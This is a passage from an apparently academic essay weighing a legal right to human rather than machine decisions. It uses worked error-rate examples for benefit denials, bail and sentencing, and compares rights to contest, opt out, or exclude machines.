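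The eBay example shows people can be satisfied with an automated decision, but most disputes on a shopping site involve far less than a defendant's liberty or a family's income, and eBay's customers can shop elsewhere. Coglianese expects that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions, and on his reasoning that demand would be justified wherever the machine was better. That leaves open what counts as better. A more accurate machine could still give a worse decision if a good decision includes a hearing and an official who answers for the result. If only accuracy, speed and cost count, the defenders of human decisions have already lost the argument.

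Woods argues in *Robophobia* that people are biased against machines and that this bias harms them. He thinks an algorithm should be judged by whether it outperforms the current method, not by whether it has flaws. He cites studies in which patients preferred a human provider even after hearing that the human was less effective. He describes how Arizona's governor shut down Uber's self-driving car programme after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Crashes involving human drivers killed 1,010 people in the state in 2018 and drew no comparable response.

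The comparison with Arizona's other drivers is not quite fair, because they drove vastly more miles than Uber's few cars, so it would be better to compare deaths per mile. The studies of patients are more relevant, but they don't prove bias by themselves. A patient who accepts a less effective doctor might be making a mistake about the risk, or might knowingly accept the extra risk in exchange for an explanation and some sympathy. Woods acknowledges that some patients feel human doctors treat them with more dignity, and that human control might be a real gain for them. His evidence is a good reason to tell people the error rates before they choose, but it doesn't show that everyone who still chooses a human is irrational.

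### When officials make twice as many mistakes

A numerical example shows the conflict between accuracy and the other values. Suppose 10,000 people are entitled to a benefit, and a machine would wrongly refuse 2% of them while officials would wrongly refuse 4%. Replacing the machine with officials would raise the number of wrongful denials from 200 to 400.

If the machine's errors and the officials' errors are independent, officials would also wrongly refuse only about 8 of the 200 people the machine wrongly refuses. The other 192 lose only if the machine decides, and a different 392 lose only if officials do. The 192 and the 392 have the same kind of complaint, that another available method would have got their case right. The 192 can't defeat the case for using the machine just by pointing to its mistakes about them, because the 392 can make the same objection to using officials.

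The answer may be different if the machine's errors fall mainly on one group. Suppose 1,000 of the claimants are self-employed. The machine wrongly refuses 11% of them and 1% of everyone else, which still comes to 200 people, while officials wrongly refuse 4% of both groups. Human decisions would cut a self-employed person's risk by almost two-thirds but make everyone else's risk four times as high. The self-employed have a strong case against bearing more than half of the errors for the sake of a good average. This is an argument from accuracy, since officials make fewer errors than the machine on their claims. The agency could send only those claims to officials, which would reduce the total number of wrongful refusals to 130.

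Suppose the machine is better for everybody, but someone still wants a human to decide her case. In benefit cases, she bears the main risk of a wrongful denial. Adults are allowed to take other risks with their own interests, such as refusing a recommended treatment or appearing in court without a lawyer. If she knows that choosing an official will double her risk and still wants one, respect for her judgement is a good reason to let her.

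A person's claim to accept a risk for herself covers only risks that fall mostly on her. Her children may lose the income too, and they did not choose the risk. In a bail case, a defendant who chooses the less accurate decision-maker also chooses for the people he might hurt if released. A person may also be guessing if the agency hasn't published its error rates. Some people will choose an official because they hope to deceive one, so the option may increase wrongful grants.

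Her choice can also make other claimants wait longer. If 500 people ask for an official and each decision takes an hour, officials spend 500 hours that they could have spent on 250 two-hour appeals. If a third of those appeals would have succeeded, about 83 people with good claims have to wait. The agency can avoid this by hiring more staff. A moderate expense does not seem enough to defeat a serious moral claim, or rights would protect people only when respecting them was free. Expense is a better reason to refuse a human decision when the stakes are small.

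Errors imposed on unwilling people are harder to justify. If 9,500 of the 10,000 claimants would rather have the machine, giving everyone a human official adds 190 wrongful denials among those 9,500. They have the same interest in their benefits as the 500 who prefer a human. It is hard to say the rule protects their right when they would waive it if they could. Huq gives a real example of harm to other people. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using an effective program for finding defective water pipes and returned to human judgement, which found far fewer of them. A resident could not accept that risk only for herself, because crews might leave a neighbour's bad pipe in the ground.

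Higher stakes strengthen the case for a human decision only if the value of that decision grows faster than the harm from its additional errors. Defenders of human decisions usually say that the right matters most when a decision can ruin someone's life, but a mistake then does more harm too. If a human decision adds 2 percentage points to the risk of a wrongful denial, and a wrongful denial does $2,000 of harm, the added risk costs each claimant $40 on average, which many might accept for a hearing. If a wrongful denial does $100,000 of harm, the same added risk costs each claimant $2,000.

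### Contesting, opting out and excluding machines

The three legal forms of the right distribute these errors differently. The table uses the same 10,000 people and assumes that 5% opt out when they can. The last column adds an appeal to a human in every arrangement, assuming that half of the people wrongly refused appeal and that the reviewer corrects 60% of their cases.

| Who makes the first decision | Wrongly refused at first | Wrongly refused after appeals |
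| --- | --- | --- |
| The machine | 200 | 140 |
| The machine, except for those who opt out | 210 | 147 |
| Officials, with machines excluded | 400 | 280 |

A right to contest produces the fewest wrongful denials here because it adds a human check to the more accurate decision-maker. The figure of 280 may overstate how well the officials do, since a reviewer from the same office might repeat their mistakes. But the table leaves out wrongful grants, and a right to contest would do much worse if reviewers were easy to deceive or hardly anyone appealed.

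Contesting a decision also satisfies many of the claims that don't depend on accuracy. A person who objects can speak to someone, give evidence, receive reasons and hold an official answerable. But a claimant who is too ill or frightened to object gets none of this, and a hearing six months after the payments stop may come too late. In the most serious cases, an official could contact the claimant before a refusal takes effect. That would also meet part of Susienka's concern about people who never appeal the machine's correct refusal.

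An opt-out has a narrower justification. It suits people who want a human decision for its own sake and will bear most of the risk. It adds few errors if few people use it, and it does not force a human decision on anyone who would find one humiliating. But *The right to human decision* (2026) warns that the line between human and AI decisions is not always clear, and that hybrid decision-makers will blur it further. If an official reads only an AI summary of the file and accepts the AI's recommendation, a claimant who opted out has not received the human decision she asked for.

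Excluding machines needs the strongest justification, because it takes the choice away from people who would prefer the lower error rate. For routine benefit calculations, none of the arguments above seems strong enough to justify doubling the number of wrongful denials. The case for excluding machines is stronger for decisions about imprisonment. An appeal can't give back months already spent in prison, and the decision condemns a person in the name of the community, so it matters more that someone is accountable for it.

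The meaning of "more accurate" is also less clear in sentencing. A program can be better than a judge at predicting who will reoffend, and Huq would allow machines to make such predictions. But a sentence also depends on how much punishment the crime deserves and how much weight to give a defendant's remorse or family, and reasonable judges disagree about both. Without an agreed right answer, nobody can say that the machine gets 2% of sentences wrong and the judge 4%. A state could use the program's prediction and still require a judge to decide the sentence, without knowingly giving up accuracy on the questions left to the judge.
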